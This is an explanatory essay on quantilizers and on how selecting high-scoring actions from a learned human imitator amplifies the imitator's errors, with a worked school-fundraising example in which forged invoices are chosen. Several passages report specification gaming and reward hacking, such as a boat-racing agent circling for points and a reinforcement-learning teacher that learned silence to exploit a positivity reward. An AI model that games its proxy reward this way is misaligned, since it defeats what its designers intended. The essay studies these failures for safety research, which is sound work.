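# How selecting the best actions from a learned imitator exploits the imitator's errors

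## Quantilizers, imitators and the errors imitators make

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing an AI system's actions. It takes a distribution of actions that people might plausibly take, ranks them by estimated quality, and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in *Quantilizers* (2016), while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Quantilizing is a compromise between copying people, which is fairly safe but limits the system to roughly human performance, and maximizing a score, which can go badly wrong when the score is inaccurate.

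Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, but designers can train an imitator, a model that learns from records of what people did. One mistake imitators make is to give probability to actions that people would almost never take. A rule that searches the imitator's suggestions for high scores may pick these actions rather than ones people would plausibly take.

### Why not just maximize

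Designers usually give a system a goal by having it maximize a number, the proxy utility U(a) of an action a, which only approximates what they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where a high proxy utility did not achieve the designer's goal. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, because that scored better than finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

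Scores like these are often decent guides within the range of actions a person would try. The maximizer leaves that range because the highest-scoring action is likely to be one whose score doesn't reflect what the designer wants. People given the same rough instruction mostly stay within the range because they follow many unwritten constraints.

Having the system only imitate people would forgo most of the reason for building it. A quantilizer instead starts from the distribution of human actions and favors those its utility function ranks higher. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system asked to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan, even if its flawed utility function ranks it first, provided that the starting distribution gives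 the plan a very low probability. The same condition addresses the worry that a mild agent might build a maximizer and delegate to it. In both cases, the protection comes entirely from the low probability the starting distribution gives the action.

### The rule, with ten actions

Call the starting distribution the base distribution, and write b(a) for the probability it gives to action a. Fix a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer then works as follows:

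1. Rank the actions by proxy utility, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up base probability, until the total reaches q. The actions covered so far form the top set, S.
3. Draw one action from the base distribution restricted to S, which means dividing each probability by q so that they again sum to one. If the last action straddles the boundary, only the part that fits counts.

Suppose a system has to raise money for a village school over one weekend. The proxy utility is money raised, in hundreds of pounds, and q is 0.2.

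| Action | Proxy utility | Base probability | Probability after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send past donors forged invoices | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Ask a local firm to match donations | 40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Hold an auction | 30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Organize a sponsored run | 25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Hold a bake sale | 15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Run a raffle | 14 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wash cars | 10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Play music in the street | 6 | 0.10 | 0 |
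| Put out collection tins | 3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The first three actions account for 0.15 of the base probability. The sponsored run has another 0.15, but only 0.05 of that fits within the 0.2 limit, so the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Expected takings rise from £1,676 under the base distribution to £3,425 under the quantilizer. The quantilizer sends the forged invoices one time in twenty, whereas a maximizer would send them every time.

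At q = 1, the rule reproduces the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

### Taylor's bound

Write Q(a) for the probability of a after selection. Inside the top set Q(a) equals b(a)/q, at the boundary it is that or less, and below the boundary it is zero. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q.

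Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, standing for harm that the proxy utility misses. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a)c(a).

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base. With q = 0.1 the factor is 10, and with q = 0.01 it is 100. In the school example, if the forged invoices do 1,000 units of harm and everything else does none, the expected harm is 10 for the base, 50 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer. The quantilizer therefore reaches its upper bound, which in this example is five times the base's expected harm.

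The bound is attractive because the designer needs to know nothing about c except its sign. Taylor also proved a converse, that among all rules that satisfy the bound for every such cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. If a rule gave some action more probability than b(a)/q, the bound would fail for a cost that falls on that action alone. Every rule that satisfies the bound must therefore respect the cap on each action, and expected proxy utility is highest when the top-ranked actions are filled to their caps first, as the quantilizer does.

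Carey splits true performance into the proxy utility plus an implicit reward that nobody specified. If the implicit reward is never positive, and averages no worse than −k under human demonstrations, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. If the implicit reward can instead be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because ordinary human actions may have large hidden harms that large hidden benefits cancel out, and selecting on the proxy can keep the harms while losing the benefits.

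MIRI's announcement also lists repeated decisions as a weakness of quantilizers. An agent that quantilizes two successive decisions separately, each at q = 0.1, can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as the base distribution does, and each further decision at the same q can multiply that factor by 10.

### The imitator takes the human's place

Let h(a) be the true probability that the human demonstrator takes action a in the given situation. With h as the base, Taylor's bound says what a designer would like to hear: at most 1/q times the harm a person would do. But h is not available. A particular person meets a particular situation about once and leaves behind a single action. Only by pooling many records from many situations can a model learn to predict, and its prediction m(a) is the imitator. With m as the base the bound becomes

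Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ m(a)c(a).

This bound still holds, but it now limits the quantilizer's harm to a multiple of the *imitator's* harm. How small that limit is depends on the imitator's training.

Developers usually train imitators by maximum likelihood: they adjust the model until it gives the recorded human actions as much probability as possible. With plenty of data this amounts to making a particular KL divergence small. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another,

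KL(P‖R) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/R(a)),

and it is zero only when the two agree. It is not symmetric, and nearly everything here hangs on the asymmetry. Maximum likelihood controls KL(h‖m), with the human first. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) contains a guarantee of this form for behavior cloning (the standard name for supervised imitation), with leading terms that shrink, up to a logarithm, in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

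KL(h‖m) weights each action by the probability that the human takes it. The penalty is severe if the model gives almost no probability to an action people often take. An action people never take contributes zero, whatever probability the model gives it, so the model is penalized only indirectly, because that probability is missing from other actions. Suppose an imitator puts a share ε of its probability on things people never do and is otherwise perfect. Its divergence is −log(1 − ε), so 1% of misplaced probability gives a divergence of about 0.01, which a developer could easily miss. For the same imitator, KL(m‖h) is infinite.

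Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, state this as a small proposition. A trusted policy never takes some action, the imitator takes it with a tiny probability, and a third policy copies the imitator. Both the trusted policy and the third policy can be arbitrarily close to the imitator, yet the third policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite, so staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the trusted policy. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a model that accounts properly for its uncertainty should assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little information to rule them out. They therefore don't regard the misplaced probability as a sign of careless training.

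The imitator overestimates an action's probability when m(a) > h(a) and underestimates it when m(a) < h(a). The error mass ε is the total probability the imitator assigns to actions the human would almost never take, which are its worst overestimates.

When the imitator underestimates an action's probability, the human-relative cap still holds, because Q(a) is at most m(a)/q, which is less than h(a)/q. But the quantilizer is less useful, because good human actions come up too rarely. The Alignment Forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives an example in which a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku, but the AI can't do it the way the human does, so its imitation of the human hardly ever fills in a correct grid. A quantilizer built on that imitation will hardly ever solve the puzzle either, unless q is extremely small.

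When the imitator overestimates an action's probability, the quantilizer's expected cost is no longer capped relative to the human's. Suppose real volunteers would send the forged invoices one time in 10,000 and choose the bake sale correspondingly more often, while the imitator gives the invoices a probability of one in 100. The human's expected cost is then 0.1, and the quantilizer's is still 50. That is five times the imitator's cost, as guaranteed, but 500 times the human's. In general, the imitator's expected cost equals the human's plus Σ (m(a) − h(a))c(a), and one overestimate with a large enough c(a) can outweigh all the other terms in that sum.

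The two errors aren't completely separate, because probabilities sum to one. An imitator that underestimates how often people stop and ask for permission must overestimate how often they do something else, possibly something worse.

People disagree about how practical quantilizers are. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Commenters under the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* think one could be built now. They suggest taking a language model or human imitator that one believes is safe, sampling from it to estimate what score marks the top few percent of actions, and then sampling until an action beats that score. One commenter says this works only if one trusts the model to predict the safe distribution correctly. Another points out that language models are trained on a vast amount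 of fiction, which may skew their predictions of what people do.

In Carey's own experiments, selection came before imitation. The quantilizers ranked the human demonstrations, kept the best-scoring fraction q, and trained an imitator on those. Because the selection was among things people had actually done, it could not exploit an imitator's errors, although the model trained afterwards could still make some. The drawback is that this method can select only from recorded behavior, and a small q discards most of the data. Across three simulated tasks, these quantilizers did better on the true objective than reinforcement learners trained on the proxy. They compared less well with plain imitation. The strictest version, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation in a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only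 task where the theory offered a guarantee.

### Best-of-n and KL-regularized policies

Two other rules select from a base distribution, and both are far more common in practice. Best-of-n draws n samples from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility. It resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n. If F is the share of the base's probability that scores no higher than a given action, and ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies that action's probability by n·F^(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives this formula. The factor never exceeds n, so the argument behind Taylor's bound still holds with n in place of 1/q. Unlike a quantilizer, best-of-n has no sharp cutoff. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 multiplies the probability of every action in the top tenth by ten and discards the rest. Best-of-10 multiplies the probability of the very best actions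 by nearly ten, of an action at the 90th percentile by about 3.9 and of a median action by 0.02, and about a third of its choices come from outside the top tenth.

A KL-regularized policy maximizes expected proxy utility minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the base. Reinforcement learning on language models often uses this objective. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the exact solution multiplies each base probability by e^(U(a)/β) and rescales. The penalty limits the average log of the probability ratio between the policy and the base, whereas a quantilizer puts a fixed cap on the ratio itself. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two at different points in a single family of penalties.

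Selection strength is how hard such a rule selects, and it can be measured by 1/q, by n, or by the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the base. A quantilizer makes each selected action 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, so the divergence is log(1/q). Using natural logarithms, that is 2.3 for q = 0.1 and 4.6 for q = 0.01. The divergence is a little lower when an action at the boundary only partly fits in the selected fraction. In the school example, it is 1.33 instead of log 5, or 1.61.

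For best-of-n, the usual expression for the KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. In their counterexample, the base policy gives each of two outcomes probability one half. The divergence then can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, because further samples change nothing once the better outcome has been drawn, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the expression is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two outputs share a score, and the distribution function of the scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

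Language models satisfy none of these conditions exactly, but they can come close. Beirami and colleagues calculate that the error in the formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single output has probability above δ. For long texts, δ is often tiny enough for the formula to work well, but it doesn't work well for a short list of actions like the ten above.

KL divergence alone is also a poor way to compare selection strength across methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They also point out that a policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to reward, and that a very small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behavior.

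### Two faults that look alike

When a quantilizer takes a harmful action, the proxy utility may have scored the action too highly, or the imitator may have made it more probable than it is among the people it imitates. The forged invoices in the altered example involve both errors, since they do not help the school and volunteers hardly ever send them.

Taylor designed the quantilizer to handle the first fault, an inaccurate proxy. If the base distribution matches human behavior, the quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times likelier than it is among people, however much the proxy overrates it. If the imitator is inaccurate, that limit applies to the imitator's probability for the action instead of its frequency among people. This error does little damage alone. With a perfectly accurate utility function, a high-scoring action whose probability the imitator overestimated would be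 a good idea that people don't have, and there would also be no reason to quantilize. Large-scale harm requires an action that the imitator wrongly rates as likely for a human and the proxy wrongly rates as excellent.

The two faults also need different remedies, because better reward data does not correct m(a) and more demonstrations do not correct U(a). Evidence about one fault is easy to mistake for evidence about the other. Gao and colleagues started from language models trained on human demonstrations, selected with a learned proxy reward, and scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. As selection grew stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, which is a measure of proxy error. They did not compare the starting model with the people who wrote its demonstrations, and the same rise and fall could have occurred with a flawless imitator.

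## How selection changes the share of overestimated actions

Dividing the human's probability for an action by the imitator's gives a measure of the imitator's error that leaves the proxy out:

r(a) = h(a)/m(a).

If r(a) = 1, the imitator predicts the action's probability correctly. If r(a) = 0.5, people take the action half as often as the imitator predicts. So r is below 1 for actions the imitator overestimates, above 1 for actions it underestimates, and close to zero for actions in the error mass. Whether selecting on utility makes the imitator's errors more common depends on how r varies along the utility ranking.

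Over actions drawn from the imitator, the average of r is always 1:

Σ m(a)r(a) = Σ h(a) = 1.

This is true of good and bad imitators alike, provided that m(a) is above zero wherever h(a) is. If the imitator gives zero probability to actions that make up 3% of human behavior, the average of r is only 0.97 before any selection. Language models usually meet this condition. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a model with the standard softmax output gives every permitted text some probability, unless the sampling settings exclude some texts.

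### The covariance identity

A quantilizer picks each action in the top set S with probability m(a)/q. The average of r over its choices is therefore

Σ (m(a)/q)(h(a)/m(a)) = h(S)/q,

where the sum runs over S and h(S) is the human's total probability of acting within S. The imitator gives S a probability of exactly q, so h(S)/q compares how often people act in the top set with how often the imitator predicts they will.

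Now let 1_S be 1 for actions in S and 0 for the rest, with a fraction for an action that straddles the boundary. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is negative when one tends to be low where the other is high. Under m, the average of 1_S is q, the average of r is 1, and the average of their product is h(S). So Cov(1_S, r) = h(S) − q, and dividing by q gives

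h(S)/q = 1 + Cov(1_S, r)/q.

Selection lowers the average of r only if r is lower on average in the top set than elsewhere. If the two averages are equal, the covariance is zero and the selected actions are, on average, as human as the unselected ones. If r is higher on average in the top set, the selected actions are more human.

Developers can't calculate r(a) for a single action, because h(a) is unknown, but h(S) is easier to estimate. They can hold back some human records from training, use samples from the imitator to find the score that marks its top 1% in each recorded situation, and count how often the person's real action scored higher. If the imitator gives the top set the right total probability, this should happen about 1% of the time. If it happens 50 times in 10,000 records instead of 100, h(S)/q is around 0.5. The test doesn't cover situations unlike the recorded ones, and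 a smaller q requires more records.

The ratio h(S)/q is also a net figure. Suppose half the probability in S lies on actions nobody takes, and the other half on actions people take twice as often as the imitator predicts. Then h(S)/q is exactly 1, although half of what the quantilizer selects is error. To follow the errors themselves, let e(a) be 1 for actions in the error mass and 0 otherwise. The same algebra gives

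contamination = ε + Cov(1_S, e)/q.

Here a positive covariance means that selection increases contamination. Replacing e with the harm c(a) gives the expected harm after selection, which can rise even when contamination doesn't, if the high-scoring errors are the more harmful ones.

### The baseline without selection

An average r of 1 might suggest that plain sampling from the imitator treats overestimates and underestimates evenly. It doesn't, as the reverse ratio m/h makes clear. Its average under m is

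Σ m(a)²/h(a) = 1 + χ²(m‖h),

where χ²(m‖h) = Σ (m(a) − h(a))²/h(a) is the chi-squared divergence of m from h. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the divergence in this form, as the average of the probability ratio minus one, with the average taken under the first distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, so an imitator with any error at all produces actions that it overestimates, on average, by this measure. The reason is almost mechanical: an overestimated action turns up in the samples more often precisely because the imitator overestimates it.

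The average of r can be 1 while the average of m/h is above 1. For example, a person chooses each of two actions half the time, and the imitator predicts 80% and 20%. The values of r are 0.625 and 2.5, and their average under the imitator is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. The values of m/h are 1.6 and 0.4, and their average under the imitator is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36.

Like KL(m‖h), the chi-squared divergence is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an action that people never take. For real imitators, the more useful baseline for measuring the effect of selection is ε, the share of samples that come from the error mass before selection.

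### Half a percent of error, at the top and elsewhere

The forged invoices example can be extended from ten possible actions to thousands. Sending forged invoices still has the highest proxy utility. Real volunteers do it once in a million times, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator's probabilities for all other actions are slightly too low by the same factor, so their relative proportions are correct.

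With q = 1%, the top set contains 1% of the imitator's probability. Forging invoices accounts for 0.5% and the next-best actions for the other 0.5%, so the quantilizer forges invoices half the time. A quantilizer with the true human distribution as its base would forge them with probability 0.000001/0.01, or 0.01% of the time.

In the identity, r is 0.0002 for the invoices and about 1.005 for everything else. The human's probability of acting in S is 0.000001 + 0.005 × 1.005, or about 0.00503. Subtracting 0.01 gives a covariance of about −0.00497, so h(S)/q = 1 − 0.497 = 0.503.

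The imitator gives the invoices a probability of 0.5% instead of one in a million, which makes them 5,000 times too likely. The quantilizer then multiplies that probability by 100, the most that Taylor's bound allows, and raises it to 50%. Without the imitator's error, the same multiplication would leave the invoices rare, at one in 10,000.

For this imitator KL(h‖m) is only about 0.005, while the chi-squared divergence χ²(m‖h) is about 25, nearly all of it from the invoices.

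If the same 0.5% of error is instead spread evenly over the utility ranks, every slice of the ranking contains 0.5% error, including the top 1%. The quantilizer's selections then contain 0.5% error for any q, the same as without selection. If the error lies entirely at the bottom of the ranking, because the imitator sometimes produces gibberish that scores badly, selection removes all of it.

| Where the misplaced 0.5% lies | Contamination before selection | Contamination at q = 1% | h(S)/q |
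|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the utility ranking | 0.5% | 50% | 0.503 |
| Evenly over the ranking | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.000 |
| At the bottom | 0.5% | 0% | 1.005 |

In the even case, which is a useful control, erroneous actions are still 5,000 times as common as they are among people. Each one in the top set becomes 100 times as likely as under plain sampling, but the total share of erroneous actions stays the same because the quantilizer drops those ranked below that set.

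The effect of errors in the score similarly depends on which outputs they fall on. Wahi computed exact results for two flawed proxies on a base distribution over five outputs. One proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs. Under best-of-n, true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.68 as n increased, then fell toward 0.10 as the worse of those two outputs came to be selected most often. The other proxy had its largest error on the most common output, and true quality fell from the start. An error that adds the same constant to every score does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking.

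A policy's distance from the base also doesn't determine how large its error is. In another of Wahi's examples, the base gives three outputs equal probability, and the proxy scores one of them too high. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.28 from the base gives that output less probability than the base does, while a policy with a divergence of only 0.013 gives it more and has the larger error.

A limit on the imitator's overall error does restrict how bad the covariance can be. No covariance exceeds the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

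|h(S)/q − 1| ≤ √((1/q − 1) · χ²(h‖m)).

The divergence now takes the human distribution first, and for the invoice imitator it is only 0.005. At q = 1%, the bound allows h(S)/q to fall to about 0.3, and the actual value is 0.503. At q = 0.5%, the bound allows the ratio to fall almost to zero, and it does, because the invoices then fill the whole top set. Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee with a similar square-root penalty for a different problem, the loss of true reward when a policy optimizes a flawed proxy.

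### KL-regularized policies and best-of-n

Nothing in the derivation depends on a sharp cutoff. If a rule multiplies each m(a) by some nonnegative weight w(a) and rescales, the average of r over its choices is

1 + Cov(w, r)/W,

where W is the average weight under m. For a quantilizer, w is 1_S and W is q. For best-of-n with no ties, w is n·F^(n−1) and W is 1. In the invoice example, best-of-100 sends the invoices whenever they appear among its 100 draws, which happens 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, of the time.

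For a KL-regularized policy, w is e^(U(a)/β), which gives

average of r = 1 + Cov(e^(U/β), r)/Z,

with Z the average of e^(U/β) under m. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives a reweighting formula of this kind for the quality of a language model's outputs. Gans uses it to show that if the score equals true quality, exponential tilting can't lower average quality, since quality and an increasing function of quality can't have a negative covariance.

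The relevant covariance is with e^(U/β), and it can have the opposite sign from the covariance with U, as another example from Gans shows. Three outputs have base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and quality have a positive covariance under the base because the reward ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third is rare. Mild tilting raises average quality from 0.74 to a peak of about 0.86, but as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the third output and average quality drops to 0.4.

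The reward is at fault in that example, but the same probabilities and scores can illustrate a fault in the imitator. Suppose people choose the three outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001, so the imitator now overestimates the third by a factor of 200. The covariance of U and r is again positive, but contamination rises from 2% without tilting to 10% at β = 0.02 and 69% at β = 0.005. At β = 0.02 the average of r is 1.10, which looks like an improvement, because the policy has also moved toward the first output, which the imitator underestimates. A developer who checked only the overall correlation between score and error, or only the average of r, would miss the rise in contamination.

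Laidlaw and colleagues describe a similar reversal with proxy rewards in a traffic simulator. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when they optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked a highway on-ramp, so highway traffic ran freely while cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The correlation broke down because the optimized policy no longer drove in the ordinary way.

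Tilting also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while quantilizing depends only on their order. If the forged invoices score D more than all other actions, which score the same, a KL-regularized policy forges invoices half the time once D/β reaches about 5.3, and 99% of the time at 10. A quantilizer at q = 1% forges them half the time however large D becomes.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this kind of amplification in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, as both the imitator and the student in a chat. A reinforcement learning agent played the teacher, and its reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as rated by a second model. The agent's total KL divergence from the imitator could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (units of KL divergence under natural logarithms) per conversation. An empty reply from the student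 counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student mostly fell silent too. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all of its allowed divergence to move toward silence and got part of the way. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untuned model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

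To argue that the silence was an imitator error, Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000, and that it seems implausible for even one real conversation in 22,000 to have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data while staying within 10 nats of the imitator. For any policy π,

KL(π‖h) − KL(π‖m) = the average under π of log(m(a)/h(a)),

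so if they are right, the agent's behavior consisted, on average, of things the imitator overestimates. The estimate of how often teachers stay silent is a judgment, since they did not count conversations. A positive difference would also not prove by itself that selection was responsible, because plain sampling from the imitator already has a positive average, KL(m‖h). The better evidence for selection is that the untuned model rarely produced these silent conversations and the optimized agents produced them routinely.

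### When selection is a search for the imitator's mistakes

A quantilizer with a learned base can accurately be described as searching for the imitator's mistakes when errors make up a far larger share of the selected actions than of the imitator's ordinary output, as when forged invoices go from 0.5% to 50%. The rule never computes h or r, and it selects the mistakes only because they score well. Similarly, Wahi argues that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on a flawed evaluator's errors, even if the optimizer doesn't represent them.

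Selection does not increase the share of errors when the errors are unrelated to utility rank. If 30% of an imitator's actions are errors spread evenly over the ranking, about 30% of the selected actions will be errors too. Choosing a larger q won't change that, so the only remedy is a better imitator. If the errors are concentrated at the top of the ranking, weaker selection reduces their share. In the invoice example, raising q to 10% lowers it from 50% to 5%. A bad action can appear in the selected output in either case, so developers need to compare selected with unselected samples to tell which case they have.

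## Why overestimates gather among high-utility actions

Selection raises contamination only if the imitator's errors rank higher by proxy utility than its output as a whole. Scarce data, the fact that probabilities can't be negative, and the training objective can all make an imitator assign probability to actions people don't take. These causes affect worthless actions as well as high-scoring ones, although data are often scarcest near the top of the ranking. A flawed proxy makes errors much more likely to rank high, because it may give its best scores to actions that people avoid for good reason.

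### Few demonstrations near the top

Suppose an imitator learns from 10,000 records of what volunteers did to raise money. Its estimates for the top 1% of actions by proxy utility rest on only 100 of those records, compared with 9,900 for everything else. Scarce data alone doesn't favor overestimates. An imitator that only copied recorded frequencies would give zero probability to any action missing from the records, so a quantilizer built on it could never pick something no volunteer had done. The problem arises when the imitator generalizes, as a useful one must, and has to guess which unrecorded actions people would take.

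The missing mass is the total probability of everything absent from a sample. The Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of actions that occur exactly once in the sample by the number of records. This works because removing a record makes its action new to the remaining records if and only if that action occurred once. The share of such records therefore indicates how often the next record will show a new action.

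The estimate also works within a region. Suppose 60 of the 100 top-ranked records are one-offs, against 900 of the other 9,900. The estimate is then that the data is missing about 60% of what people do in the top region and about 9% of what they do elsewhere. An imitator that gives both regions the right total probability has to guess how to distribute those shares. If nine-tenths of the guessed probability falls on actions people would never take, errors make up 54% of the imitator's output in the top region and about 8% elsewhere. A quantilizer at q = 1% would then raise the share of errors from under 9% overall to 54%. Counting how often held-out human actions land in the top region wouldn't reveal this, because the imitator's total for the region is correct.

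Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result of this kind for language models. They assume that every training document is true and concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch on a given day. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it assigns the same probability have the correct total probability. Such a model must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. It must assign some probability to true statements that weren't in its training data, and it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous plausible falsehoods.

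In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their exact bound subtracts a term for miscalibration and another for sampling error. The sampling term is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with 100 million, so the bound is weak for small datasets.

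Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts about movies recurred in the training data. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements at a time. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50%. This smaller increase fits the theory because miscalibration rose too. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, but made the models overconfident about what they had seen. An imitator trained this way would probably invent fewer actions, but it would also give less probability to real human actions missing from its training data.

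More data reduces the missing mass slowly when behavior is varied. For sequences of three or more words from web pages, the Good-Turing estimate of this mass is still substantial after 10 million samples. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some of it to false ones. More data alone can't eliminate these errors as long as the model gives probability to statements it hasn't seen.

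These theorems assume that the training data offers no clue about which unseen statements are true, but human behavior usually does offer clues. A model can learn that volunteers don't commit fraud even if its data doesn't record every fraud they declined to commit. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that follow rules. How often the imitator errs therefore depends both on the missing mass, which measures how much it must guess, and on how regular human behavior is, which determines how often those guesses are wrong.

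In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a model called Allie to imitate human players, using 91 million online games and without telling it which moves are legal. On average, it gave illegal moves a total probability of 0.2%. The figure was the same in positions reached by random legal moves, which look little like human play. Allie generalized extremely well, but if a proxy ranked illegal moves first, a quantilizer at q = 1% could still choose one up to 20% of the time.

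An imitator may also encounter situations that its training data doesn't cover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds the errors of behavior cloning using the missing mass, which is the probability that the demonstrator reaches a situation absent from the data. The bound covers errors of any kind, so it doesn't show whether the imitator's mistakes in those situations score well or badly.

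### Near zero, the error can only be upward

If people never take an action, an imitator can overestimate its probability but can't underestimate it. The same is nearly true of rare actions. If people take a group of actions 0.1% of the time in total, the imitator can underestimate the group's probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, but can overestimate it by up to 99.9.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that a model of real language should give even ungrammatical strings a positive probability. But a positive probability tells us only the direction of the error, not its size. As Kalai and Vempala note, a model that gives every string positive probability may still rarely hallucinate if the probabilities of false strings are small enough.

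The size of the overshoot depends on how the model errs. A neural network computes a score for each action, exponentiates it and rescales the results to sum to one. An error of +2 in the score multiplies the unscaled probability by about 7.4, and an error of −2 divides it by the same factor. If the two errors are equally common, the average multiplier is about 3.8. Rescaling would cancel this if every action's score were equally noisy. But if the scores are noisier for actions with little data, probability moves from common actions to rare ones. A group of rare actions with a true total of 0.1% would then receive nearly 0.4%, unless training corrected it.

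### What 1% of noise costs

An otherwise perfect imitator with 1% of its probability misplaced has a KL(h‖m) of only about 0.01. That figure is an average, but a limit of the same size holds for each example separately. Mix 1% of any noise distribution n into a perfect imitator:

m(a) = 0.99h(a) + 0.01n(a).

The training loss on an action is −log m(a). Since m(a) is never below 0.99h(a),

−log m(a) ≤ −log h(a) − log 0.99.

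The noise therefore adds at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the loss on any example, and less on actions that the noise distribution n also produces. This bound holds for any n, whether it produces harmless gibberish or forged invoices.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme version, which it credits to van den Oord and Dambre. A model that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from a terrible one has a loss per image at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the excellent model's. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 is hard to notice.

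The same happens with long texts. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers often report the loss per token. Over 500 tokens, 4.61 nats is about 0.009 nats per token. Adding 1% noise independently at each token would raise the loss by at most 0.01 nats per token, but 99.3% of 500-token texts would then contain at least one token drawn from the noise. A tiny error in the reported loss can therefore occur with very different amounts of misplaced probability in complete texts.

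The effect on the loss would also be hard to measure directly. If the loss varies from one example to the next with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over a million examples has a standard error of 0.01 nats, as large as the effect. Comparing two models on the same examples removes much of this variation, but developers don't have a noise-free model to compare against.

Training does penalize misplaced probability, though. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying a model's probabilities on some set A by a factor s and rescaling. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss is m(A) − h(A), so a model that can make this adjustment is at a minimum only if m(A) = h(A). They apply this to the set of strings above a probability threshold to explain why base models tend to be well calibrated.

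The same calculation applies to a quantilizer's top set. At q = 1%, if people choose actions in the top set half as often as the imitator predicts, correcting the total probability it assigns to the set would reduce the loss by about 0.0015 nats. Training therefore favors this correction only weakly, and the network would have to recognize the top set without having been given the proxy.

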